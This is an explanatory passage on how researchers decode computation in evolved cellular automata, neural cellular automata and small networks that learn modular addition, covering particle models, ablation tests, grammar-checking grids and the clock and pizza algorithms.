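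Once investigators know the domains, they can build a filter that reads the ring from left to right and tracks which domain it is in. The filter outputs white while the cells fit that domain and black where they do not, then identifies the next domain. This leaves a few thin lines in the picture, the boundaries between domains, which Crutchfield and colleagues call particles. Five kinds of particle are lasting, and each moves at a fixed speed.

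| Particle | On its left | On its right | Cells moved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1s | 0s | 0 |
| γ | 0s | checkerboard | 1 to the left |
| μ | checkerboard | 1s | 1 to the right |
| η | 1s | checkerboard | 3 to the right |
| δ | checkerboard | 0s | 3 to the left |

A sixth kind, with 0s on its left and 1s on its right, lasts only one step. It then splits into a γ and a μ, with a growing checkerboard between them.

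When two particles collide, the region between them disappears, and the regions on either side determine which particle forms, if any. If a γ hits a β, the 0s between them vanish, leaving 1s on the left and checkerboard on the right, and the boundary between them is an η. In the same way, a μ and a β produce a δ, and an η and a δ produce a β. An η that catches up with a μ leaves only 1s, and a δ that catches up with a γ leaves only 0s.

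### How a boundary compares two lengths

In the diagram, a stretch of W 0s is followed by a stretch of B 1s, with more 1s to the left of the pair and more 0s to the right. Here W is 10 and B is 14. An x marks a checkerboard cell, and the boundaries have no width.

```
step  0   11110000000000111111111111110000
step  5   111100000xxxxxxxxxx1111111110000
step 10   1111xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx11110000
step 14   1111111111111111xxxxxxxxxxxx0000
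step 15   1111111111111111111xxxxxx0000000
step 16   11111111111111111111110000000000
```

Measure positions from the point where the W 0s meet the B 1s, and count cells to the right as positive.

1. The boundary at 0 splits. A γ moves left and a μ moves right, each by one cell per step.
2. At step W, the γ reaches the β at position −W and they become an η, which moves right by three cells per step. At any later step t its position is −W + 3(t − W) = 3t − 4W.
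3. At step B, the μ reaches the β at position B and they become a δ, which moves left by three cells per step. Its position is then B − 3(t − B) = 4B − 3t.
4. The η and the δ meet when 3t − 4W = 4B − 3t, so t = 2(B + W)/3. Putting this into either formula gives a position of 2(B − W).

The two become a β, which stands still. In the example they meet at step 16, eight cells to the right of the starting point, which matches the formula: 2(14 − 10) = 8. If there had been more 0s than 1s, the boundary would have ended up on the left. The formula holds as long as neither stretch is more than twice as long as the other. If B is more than 2W, the η catches the μ before the μ reaches the right-hand boundary, and the 0s disappear.

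The new boundary also increases the difference between the two states. The 24 cells start with fourteen 1s and ten 0s, a surplus of four, and end with eighteen 1s and six 0s, a surplus of twelve. In general, the surplus rises from B − W to 3(B − W). The boundary then collides with particles from further away, so the same process compares larger and larger regions until one state fills the ring.

Each cell holds a single bit, so no cell stores 10, 14 or the difference. No entry in the table contains a length, and the stretches in the example are longer than the seven cells an entry covers. The result of the comparison depends on which collision happens first, and the position where the new boundary comes to rest records it.

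This account also explains the rule's mistakes. In one ring that started with 48% 1s, the regions of 1s covered 65 cells by step 8 and the regions of 0s only 44. The later collisions compared these lengths correctly, so they produced the wrong answer. In Harding's terms, the regions misrepresented the start. In other rings the regions are right overall, but small areas of the majority state are isolated inside areas of the other state and disappear before they can join up. This second error is more common in larger rings, which is why the score drops from 0.775 to 0.728.

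The second particle rule works in nearly the same way, with stripes instead of a checkerboard, but its particles approach each other at unequal speeds. In one ring that settled into 85 1s and 64 0s, the collision that cuts off the 1s came after about 85 steps, while the one that would have cut off the 0s needed about 103, so the larger region disappeared. The particle speeds explain why this rule is worse than the other, which we couldn't learn from their scores alone.

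### Predicting the score from particles alone

Crutchfield and Mitchell (1995), in *The evolution of emergent computation*, had already proposed that the evolved rules compute with particles. But the lines in the filtered picture could still have been a by-product of a computation that the cells carried out in some other way. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested this with a model that does not use the rule table to update cells.

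They first ran the real automaton on 10,000 random rings until only domains and particles remained, and measured how often each kind of boundary occurred. The model uses these frequencies to place particles at random on a line of 149 positions. It calculates the time of the next collision from the particles' speeds, replaces the two colliding particles with their product, and repeats. If all the particles disappear in time, the remaining domain is the model's answer.

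Crutchfield and colleagues compared the models with the best particle rule, which appeared in generation 64 of its search, and five of that rule's ancestors.

| Generation | What was new | Measured score | Particle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | nearly always gives 1s, except when 1s are very rare | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 13 | expands blocks of 0s | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| 17 | usually compares the sizes of regions | 0.595 | 0.601 |
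| 18 | the β stops drifting to the right | 0.691 | 0.747 |
| 33 | no longer expands blocks | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| 64 | makes fewer errors before the particles form | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The model's worst prediction is for generation 18. That ancestor sometimes produces another pattern that lasts a long time before it dies out, and the researchers had left this pattern out of their catalogue. The model therefore covers only the last part of those runs, which usually goes well, so it predicts too high a score.

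The model is a good test because it could have failed badly, but it takes the particle frequencies from the real automaton, so it does not explain how the first few steps turn a random ring into particles. It also generates its own arrangements of particles, so the test compares only averages. A model and an automaton could both score 0.775 while failing on different kinds of ring. A stricter test would start both from the same ring each time and compare their answers one by one.

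Hordijk and colleagues also applied the method to a second task, in which all the cells must end up switching between 0 and 1 in unison. The best evolved rule succeeded every time, but its model predicted a success rate of 0.960. One reason for the difference is that the model allowed a pattern that repeats every four cells to fill the whole ring, which can't happen in a ring of 149 cells because 149 is not divisible by four.

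### A pattern that is present but not used

The checkerboard is essential to the comparison of lengths, but it appeared in the population before it was useful. The ancestor from generation 8 already produces checkerboards on some rings, although it scores no better than guessing.

Crutchfield and colleagues tested whether the checkerboard did anything at that stage by removing it. Only two entries in the table, those for 0101010 and 1010101, keep a checkerboard going, and changing either one stops it from spreading. With that change, the rules still scored 0.61 on the search's own rings and 0.500 on the hard rings. Removing the checkerboard in generation 13 also made no significant difference.

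In generation 17, the score on the hard rings fell from 0.595 to 0.54 without the checkerboard, while repeated measurements typically vary by only about 0.005. The ancestor from generation 13 had scored 0.513, so the drop is about two-thirds of the improvement since then. The score on the easier rings used in the search fell by about the same amount, from 0.92 to 0.86.

The particles explain the difference. Both ancestors produce the boundary that splits and starts a comparison of lengths. But they also produce two other kinds of boundary, left over from block expansion, and if either occurs anywhere, 0s fill the ring whatever the comparison's result. On 100 random rings with a majority of 1s, these boundaries occurred in 86% of cases for generation 13 and 12% for generation 17, so the earlier rule's comparison rarely affected its answer.

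An observer who looked only for the checkerboard would have found it in all three ancestors, and a probe trained to detect it would have worked equally well on each. But the same pattern can be useless in one system and important in a close relative, and the difference shows up only when someone removes the pattern and measures what happens. Evolutionary biologists call a trait of this kind an exaptation, one that arises without a function and acquires one later.

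Each table entry that the intervention changes applies only where seven cells in a row alternate, so the change does little to a ring that contains no checkerboard. Few interventions on a trained neural network are as specific, because a single weight usually affects the network's response to many different inputs.

### Is the particle level the right one?

Crutchfield and colleagues defend their choice of description with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The top level is what the system computes, here the majority, along with facts such as that the best rule is right on 81% of rings with a majority of 0s and 74% of the others. The bottom level is the hardware, which they compare to the full record of 0s and 1s. The middle level is the representations and the algorithm, where they place the particles. They consider the rule table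 even less helpful than the full record. They say using it would be like trying to explain how a pocket calculator finds square roots by giving the equations of motion for the electrons in its circuits.

They also think Marr should have added that in a system nobody designed, the representations have to come from the system's own behaviour, and that investigators need a formal definition to find them without relying on taste. The definition of a domain is meant to meet this need.

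Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011), in *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, question whether it does. They compared two rules for the majority task. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed the first, GKL, by hand for another purpose. The second, GP, came from a later evolutionary search. The two rules score almost the same on 149 cells, 0.815 and 0.822, but behave very differently. GKL has three domains and therefore six possible kinds of boundary, as does the best rule of Crutchfield and colleagues, which behaves very similarly. GP has at least ten domains, which allows ninety kinds of boundary.

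Marques-Pita and Rocha then compressed the two tables by removing every input that makes no difference, much as Pita later did for the elementary rules. In the mirror image of GKL, which works equally well, only two things can happen:

- A 0 becomes 1 if the cell next to it on the right and the cell three places to the right are both 1.
- A 1 becomes 0 if the cell next to it on the left and the cell three places to the left are both 0.

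GP keeps the condition on the cell three places away and relaxes the other one. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell three places to the right is 1 and at least one of three other cells is also 1: the left neighbour, the right neighbour, or the cell three places to the left. The condition for a 1 to become 0 is the mirror image. So GKL is a special case of GP, a relationship nobody had noticed from the pictures.

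Since two rules this similar have such different catalogues, many of the entries in GP's catalogue probably don't matter. Marques-Pita and Rocha point to collisions that leave both particles unchanged, and to patterns that pass through each other's gaps without any effect. They infer that many, perhaps most, of GP's domains are redundant. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the extra domains and measuring the score, as Crutchfield and colleagues had done with the checkerboard. Still, showing that a pattern fits the formal definition of a domain does not establish that the computation uses it.

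The compressed table can also explain something that the catalogue only lists. Where GKL has 1s on the left and 0s on the right, every 0 has 0s to its right and every 1 has 1s to its left, so nothing changes and the boundary stands still. With the 0s on the left, the two conditions produce this:

```
0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1
```

This is the checkerboard, growing by one cell per step on each side. So the table can help us understand the rule, at least when it compresses this well. But few people could guess from the two conditions that the rule finds a majority. To see that, one needs the moving boundaries and the lengths they compare. Marques-Pita and Rocha conclude that a full account requires both levels.

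Compression may help less with better rules. Marques-Pita and Rocha found that the higher-scoring rules need more conditions, each involving more cells. They cite a rule that scores 0.889, above the roughly 0.85 that Crutchfield and colleagues thought was close to the limit for this kind of automaton.

Another line of work tested the claim that particles carry information without starting from a catalogue of domains. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) observes that many researchers believed this but nobody had measured it. The measure it uses, local transfer entropy, asks how much a neighbour's state adds to a prediction of a cell's next state when the cell's own past is already known:

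log₂ [ p(next state | own past, neighbour) / p(next state | own past) ]

Inside a checkerboard, a cell's past already predicts that it will flip, so the neighbour's state adds no information and the value is 0. When a boundary arrives, the cell enters a state that its past made unlikely. If the past gave that state a probability of 1/8 and the neighbour's state makes it certain, the value is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

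Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, review measurements of this kind for every cell at every step in several automata. Transfer is highest along the particles, while domains mostly store information and collisions combine it. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) includes an evolved particle rule for the majority task among its examples. These measurements give independent support to the particle account. But transfer, like the mutual information that a probe detects, only measures information, so a high value along a particle does not prove that the final answer depends on that particle.

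### What made the decoding possible

Particles also appear in other tasks, and Shalizi remarks in his notebook *Particle-Based Computation* that they seem to turn up a lot when people evolve local rules for global tasks. Finding them in the majority task was easier than it would be in most systems, for several reasons. The cells form a single line, so one flat picture can show the whole history of a run. Each cell has only two states, so the picture leaves nothing out. The domains of the best rules are obvious to the eye, which Crutchfield and colleagues call fortunate. The researchers could also identify every wrong answer by counting the 1s in the starting ring, then trace it back to the step where it went wrong.

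A more recent automaton for the same task lacks some of these advantages. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, replaced the table with a small shared neural network of about 2,200 weights and trained it by gradient descent on rings of 50 cells. Each cell depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours, but it holds eight numbers instead of one bit. One is the cell's current vote. Pictures of the votes show regions of agreement forming and the majority state spreading around the ring, which Singh compares to neighbouring atoms lining up in a magnet. The pictures do not show the other seven numbers, which carry signals that training produced.

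## A neural cellular automaton that learns grammar

In a neural cellular automaton such as Singh's, the shared rule is a small neural network. The designer chooses the desired result, and training finds a rule that produces it. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google researcher who introduced these automata with three colleagues in 2020, compares the task to designing a brick so that many copies, shaken for long enough, form a cathedral.

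### From the picture to the rule

In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) grew small pictures, such as a green lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three are its colour, one marks whether it is alive, and the other twelve have no assigned meaning. The rule for updating a cell is a network with about 8,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network receives the cell's 16 numbers and how each one changes across the neighbouring cells, and outputs an amount to add to each number.

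1. Start with one live cell on an empty grid.
2. Apply the network to the cells many times. At each step, a random half of them skip the update.
3. Compare the colours with the target picture and add up the errors over the whole grid.
4. Use backpropagation to work back through all the steps, and change the parameters to reduce the total error.
5. Repeat from step 1.

Every cell uses the same parameters at every step, so the gradient for one parameter is a sum over all those uses. Suppose a rule multiplies a cell's value by w at each step. A cell that starts at 1 has the value w² after two steps, and the derivative is 2w because each use contributes w. This calculation requires states that vary smoothly. In Life, a cell jumps between 0 and 1, so a slight change to the rule usually has no effect and the gradient is zero.

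The finished rule is local, but the training is not, because backpropagation carries errors from the whole picture to every cell.

The first automata produced the picture at about the right time, but if they ran for longer, some patterns died out and others kept growing. Mordvintsev and colleagues then started most training runs from the final grids of earlier runs, which taught the rule to maintain a finished picture. The lizard regrew parts the researchers had erased, although its training had included no damage. Other patterns recovered less well until the researchers added damage to the training. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that some automata trained to protect an animal's eyes grew a third eye.

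The researchers chose the lizard, but they had no independent account of what the twelve hidden numbers should contain. Grammar provides one.

### A grid that judges arithmetic

Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a neural cellular automaton to decide whether a string of symbols is a legal arithmetic expression. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its results are provisional. The strings use five symbols: +, ×, two brackets, and "id", which stands for any number or variable. The grammar has three rules:

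- An expression (E) is a term, or an expression followed by + and a term.
- A term (T) is a factor, or a term followed by × and a factor.
- A factor (F) is id, or an expression in brackets.

Brackets can be nested to any depth. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check every string of nested brackets, because it can only keep track of a limited number of open brackets. Languages that such a machine can check are called regular.

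The CKY algorithm, a standard method for checking a string against a grammar, fills in a chart with one entry for every stretch of the string. It begins with single symbols. For each longer stretch, it then tries every place to split it and looks for a rule that joins the two parts. This is the chart for id + id × id, without the helper symbols that the algorithm uses along the way:

| First symbol | Ends at id | Ends at + | Ends at id | Ends at × | Ends at id |
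|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| id | E, T, F | – | E | – | E |
| + | | – | – | – | – |
| id | | | E, T, F | – | E, T |
| × | | | | – | – |
| id | | | | | E, T, F |

The stretch id × id is a term because it consists of a term, × and a factor. Every term is also an expression. The whole string is an expression followed by + and that term, so the top right entry contains E. The string is legal if and only if E appears there.

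Wei's automaton has a square grid with as many rows and columns as the string has symbols. The cell in row i and column j receives the i-th and j-th symbols at every step. It also holds two numbers, which start at 0. The rule has 18,658 parameters. It applies two 3 × 3 layers, one after the other, so a cell can respond to cells up to two places away in one step, although Wei describes the neighbourhood as 3 × 3.

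Training scored only one number, in the top right cell, which should be 1 for a legal string and 0 for an illegal one. After about 2,000 updates on strings of up to 12 symbols, the automaton classified all such strings correctly. It also made no errors in tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

As the automaton runs, a pattern forms in the grid, starting with the short stretches near the diagonal and spreading towards the top right corner. Wei compared one of each cell's two numbers with the chart, counting an entry as 1 if it contains E and 0 otherwise. For id + id × id, the correlation was about 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Untrained automata scored about −0.09, and ten separately trained ones averaged 0.60. Wei calls the pattern "Proto-CKY" and regards it as a physical prototype of the algorithm, related in function but different in form.

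### What the correlation leaves open

In the chart above, E appears exactly where the first and last symbols are both id. The same holds for any expression without brackets, because every stretch that begins and ends with id is legal. Wei's automaton gives each cell those two symbols, so a cell could match the chart perfectly without information from its neighbours. A correlation of 0.71 therefore does not show that the grid builds long stretches out of short ones.

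Brackets would make a better test, because a stretch that begins and ends with id may not be an expression, as with "id ) + ( id" in (id) + (id). The entries for T are less useful, although they depend on the symbols in between. Whether × binds more tightly than + does not affect whether a string is legal, so training did not require the automaton to represent terms.

The tests on long strings have a similar weakness. Their legal examples were flat, with no brackets inside brackets. A machine can check such strings with a handful of internal states, because it needs to remember only what kind of symbol came last and whether a bracket is open. The result therefore isn't evidence, as Wei takes it to be, of power beyond any machine with a fixed number of states.

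The automaton failed on purely nested strings with a depth of two or more, such as ((id)). Wei then trained another version in which nested examples of depth two to four made up about 30% of the data. This version handled pure nesting up to depth 10, and nesting up to depth 7 in strings that were also long. These depths are well beyond those in the training examples, so this is the stronger evidence that the architecture can learn something about hierarchy. However, the new version was less accurate on long strings than the first.

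Wei also trained the same architecture on two regular languages, strings of only a's and strings of a's followed by b's. It learned both, but its grids stayed almost flat, with variances of 0.003 and 0.005, compared with 0.19 for arithmetic. The grids for three other languages, two with matched brackets and one with subject–verb agreement, had variances of 0.10 to 0.20, but their correlations with the chart were only 0.22 to 0.25. Wei concludes that the pattern forms only when a task requires hierarchical analysis.

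The controls are too easy to establish this. When every symbol is an a, all the cells receive the same input and can differ only because of the grid's edges. The task with a's and b's is a fairer comparison because its cells receive different inputs, but it only requires checking that no a follows a b. Flat arithmetic expressions would be a better control because they are regular and use most of the same symbols.

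### Is the grid used?

Wei avoided trained probes, which can find structure that a network does not use, and damaged the grid directly while the automaton was running.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add noise, or reset every cell to 0 | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells at every step | 54.0% |
| Freeze the lower left half | 100% |
| Freeze a random 50% of cells | 92.3% |
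| Freeze the upper right half, where the chart would be | 85.3% |
| Freeze a random 70% of cells | 84.7% |
| Freeze a random 90% of cells | 60.3% |

A reset only restarts the calculation, because the grid starts at 0 anyway and the symbols enter again at every step. Wei, however, presents the recovery from noise and resets as the regrowth of a destroyed structure. Shuffling the cells at every step shows that their positions matter, but it would disrupt any computation that passes information across the grid, whether or not that computation resembles a chart.

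Freezing cells is more informative. Freezing the upper right half lowers accuracy more than freezing a random half of the cells, which suggests that the automaton uses that region. But accuracy is still 85% with that half frozen. Wei attributes this to simple cues, which seems likely because many of the illegal strings have obvious faults, such as two operators in a row. The lower left half contains a mirror image of the pattern, and freezing it makes no difference. So at least half of the pattern is unnecessary, like the checkerboard in the early ancestors of the evolved majority rules.

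These tests show that the automaton needs the grid to carry information to the answer cell, but not that it uses the pattern as a chart. To test this, an investigator could run the automaton on the string (id + id) × id while holding the cell for the bracketed part at the value it has when those brackets contain something illegal. If the automaton uses the pattern as a chart, it should reject the string, and an equal change to an unrelated cell should have no effect. Wei acknowledges that what the individual cells encode is still unknown.

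Wei's comparison with a Transformer shows how little we can infer about a model's mechanism from its scores. In a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every position can draw directly on any other. Like the cellular automaton, a Transformer with 165,953 parameters was perfect on strings of 1,000 symbols but failed at a nesting depth of two. However, it drew almost all its information from a few positions near the start of the string, while the automaton spread information from neighbour to neighbour.

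### How much reasoning local rules support

Much smaller automata can learn exact arithmetic. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to train systems with roughly 20 to 300 parameters. Their clearest success uses a row of cells, each with four possible states. A red cell's distance from a fixed point gives the input x, and the position of the rightmost red cell at the end gives the answer. The search chose 60 entries of the rule table and 10 starting cells, a total of 140 bits.

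After training on numbers up to 30, this automaton gave exact answers up to 1,000 for five functions, including 2x, x/3 rounded to the nearest whole number, and the remainder when x is divided by 4. Pictures of the remainder automaton show the red cell moving left four places at a time until only the remainder is left. The encoding helps because adding a constant to x only requires moving a cell a fixed distance. It failed to multiply two numbers, with less than 20% correct even on the training examples. The researchers could not tell whether the search, the encoding or the rule itself caused the failure.

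They also kept Life's rule fixed and searched only for starting positions of gliders. Two gliders were enough to add or subtract a small constant. The search failed to find a pattern that adds 1 to even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones. Random guessing did about as well as evolution, because a small change in a glider's position can change the whole result.

In another experiment, an 8 × 8 automaton controls an agent in a world where identical-looking items alternate between food and poison. One cell's value rises to about 3 after the agent eats food and falls to about 1 after it eats poison. The agent chases items when the value is high and turns on the spot when it is low. Bocchese and colleagues say that the cell "appears to modulate behavior", which they infer from seeing the two change together. Raising the cell's value by hand during a poison phase would test whether the cell affects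 behavior.

The automaton also has a separate set of slowly changing values, intended as its memory. When the researchers set these to zero, performance barely fell at first but later collapsed. They suggest that the values may do useful work, or that they may do nothing themselves but the other parameters have adapted to their presence. Removing a component can therefore mislead researchers about what it does. The researchers present their systems as a feasibility study. A small conventional network did somewhat better on the same task, scoring 0.82 against the automaton's 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

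The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a harder test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) trained a new automaton for each puzzle on its two or three examples. On 262 puzzles where the input and output grids are the same size, the standard design solved 10.7% and the best variant 12.9%. The automata had trouble with edges, absolute positions and fine local detail. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025) likewise found that these systems suit some puzzles but hit bottlenecks on others.

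Scores have since risen a great deal. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues trained one automaton with 3.5 million parameters on many puzzles and reached 48.8% with two attempts. A combination with 10.5 million parameters reached 51.3%. Small models with long-range connections scored between 44.6% and 65.8%. General-purpose language models had already scored higher. Guichard and colleagues cite 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, though on a different set of puzzles and at very high cost.

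The newer system relies on more than its local rule. Every cell starts with the same learned code for the puzzle, the parameters are trained further on the puzzle's own examples, and an outside program takes a vote over 3,264 runs. The result shows that local updates can carry out many abstract transformations, with substantial help identifying which one to apply.

Local connections alone do not prevent a neural cellular automaton from memorising an answer. Stefano Nichele, a co-author of *ARC-NCA*, argues in Quanta Magazine that a local rule can't memorise an answer and has to learn a process, because no cell sees the whole image. But the same article describes an experiment in which researchers gave a neural cellular automaton an extra memory, and when the task was only to reproduce a picture, training stored the picture there pixel by pixel. Learned processes became important once the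 researchers added noise.

Neural cellular automata make some intermediate steps visible. Etcheverry and colleagues found that in a maze, activity spreads along many corridors at once and then retreats from the dead ends, leaving only the route. An automaton with about 10,000 parameters solved every test maze of 201 × 201 cells this way.

### A learned rule that can be read

Even when the activity is visible, the rule that produces it is usually hard to read because it consists of many numbers. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with logic gates. Each gate has two inputs and fixed wiring, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes.

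To make gradient descent possible, each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions during training. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, AND becomes ab and OR becomes a + b − ab. With inputs of 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so a gate that is 70% AND and 30% OR outputs 0.3. If a higher output would reduce the error, training increases the weight of OR. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

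The researchers first trained such a circuit on Life. A cell and its eight neighbours have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of states, and the circuit learned the right output for all of them. Trained systems can rarely be checked this completely. Conway's rule fits in a sentence or two, but the circuit has 336 active gates, and a reader would still have to work out that they count live neighbours. Gliders appear when the circuit runs, but no gate represents one. Because the circuit computes Life's rule exactly, the proof that no procedure can predict every Life pattern also applies to it.

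Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit to produce a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares by specifying only the picture that should appear after 20 steps from a random start. The learned circuit had 22 active gates, but five were enough once the researchers removed those that did not affect the output. The same circuit produced the pattern on a grid four times as wide, and it repaired regions that the researchers had switched off and on again, although they hadn't trained it to do so.

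When the researchers watched the automaton run, they noticed that the checkerboard always spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. The direction must come from the five gates, since the random start has none, and someone could probably derive it from the circuit once they knew to look for it. Investigators can use a readable rule to trace a pattern they have observed back to its cause, but they may not be able to tell from the rule alone which patterns to look for.

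The circuit for the outline of a lizard has 577 active gates and uses 128 bits per cell. Each gate is as easy to read as the five in the checkerboard circuit, but there are too many to take in at a glance. According to Miotti and colleagues, training also becomes numerically unstable on larger tasks, which makes it harder to obtain a circuit for something like Wei's grammar.

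## Networks that add: one task, several internal solutions

Ordinary weights are harder to read than logic gates, but researchers have decoded small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The task suits this kind of study because every sum has an exact answer and the mathematics is familiar, so researchers can compare what they find in the network with a known structure.

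Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. The sum is 14, and the clock shows the remainder after division by 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. You can also find the answer by adding angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 o'clock is 270° from the top of the dial and 5 o'clock is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. A full turn doesn't change the direction, so the result is 60°, or 2 o'clock, without subtracting 12.

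### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small Transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, or that the numbers form a circle. The researchers chose the layout, the loss and the examples, and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

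The trained network adds two numbers a and b as follows:

1. It converts each number into a point on each of several circles, given by a cosine and a sine. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart.
2. On each circle, it combines the two points to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Writing a and b for the angles, it uses the identities cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.
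3. It gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. For 9 + 5, the identities give a cosine of 0 − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5 and a sine of about (−1 × −0.87) + 0 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

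The network needs several circles because a single circle barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is only 1/113 of a turn from the right answer, so it scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. With frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

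Nanda and colleagues found the circles when they noticed that activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform breaks such a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's codes for the numbers used only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts used five of those.

To test whether these waves were just a by-product, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did not raise it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They also tested the ten directions from which the network computes its answer, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

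### Gradual progress behind a sudden improvement

Early in training, the network got the training pairs right but did badly on new pairs, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

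Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, they could track them throughout training with two measurements. The first is the loss with only those five frequencies kept, which falls as the rotation method improves. The second is the loss on the training pairs with the five removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
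|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies | low |
| 1,400–9,400 | gradually builds the rotation method and relies on it for the training pairs | low |
| 9,400–14,000 | loses the memorised answers | rises to nearly 100% |

The network had therefore learned the rotation method well before its scores on new pairs improved. Presumably the memorised answers were still interfering. They disappeared because weight decay shrinks the weights, and the rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never made the jump, but with enough training pairs there was no delay. The researchers could define their two measurements only after decoding the finished network, and they acknowledge that they can't predict when a jump will occur.

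*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of solution in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and confirms by changing the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. It is less clear why gradient descent finds waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how particular frequencies come to dominate when training starts from random weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such an analysis presupposes that waves are relevant to addition, because it already breaks the weights into waves. It looks for the reason in the statistics of the training examples instead.

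### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also add with circles without using the rotation method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of Transformer on a clock with 59 hours. One had a standard design like Nanda's, and the other had fixed attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position draws from the others. Attention normally depends on the input, so it can multiply two quantities computed from the input, as the identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b) require. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points together before the next layer.

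Zhong and colleagues call Nanda's method the clock. They found that the network with fixed attention used another method, which they call the pizza. It works with the midpoint between the two points, which generally lies inside the circle. These are the midpoints for some pairs that add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock, where the circle has a radius of 1:

| Hours | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
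|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 0°, 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330°, 90° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 |

All these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which points to 30° one way and 210° the other. Doubling either angle gives 60°, or 2 o'clock, once full turns are ignored. Every other total has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The network can double an angle t without multiplying inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two units can together produce the absolute value of x if one passes on x when x is positive and the other passes on −x when x is negative.

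The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the dial, but so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, which have a different total. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still give a weak signal. The two methods therefore predict different scores for a candidate answer c:

- clock: cos(a + b − c)
- pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

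In the pizza formula, the right answer gets a lower score when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a number that is near 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and near 1 if it doesn't depend on the difference. The number was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with standard attention. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two input points. Under the pizza formula, the two responses should match. They were 99% similar with fixed attention but only 33% similar with standard attention.

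The researchers also removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network. It then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. An investigator who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as reasonable support for the wrong explanation.

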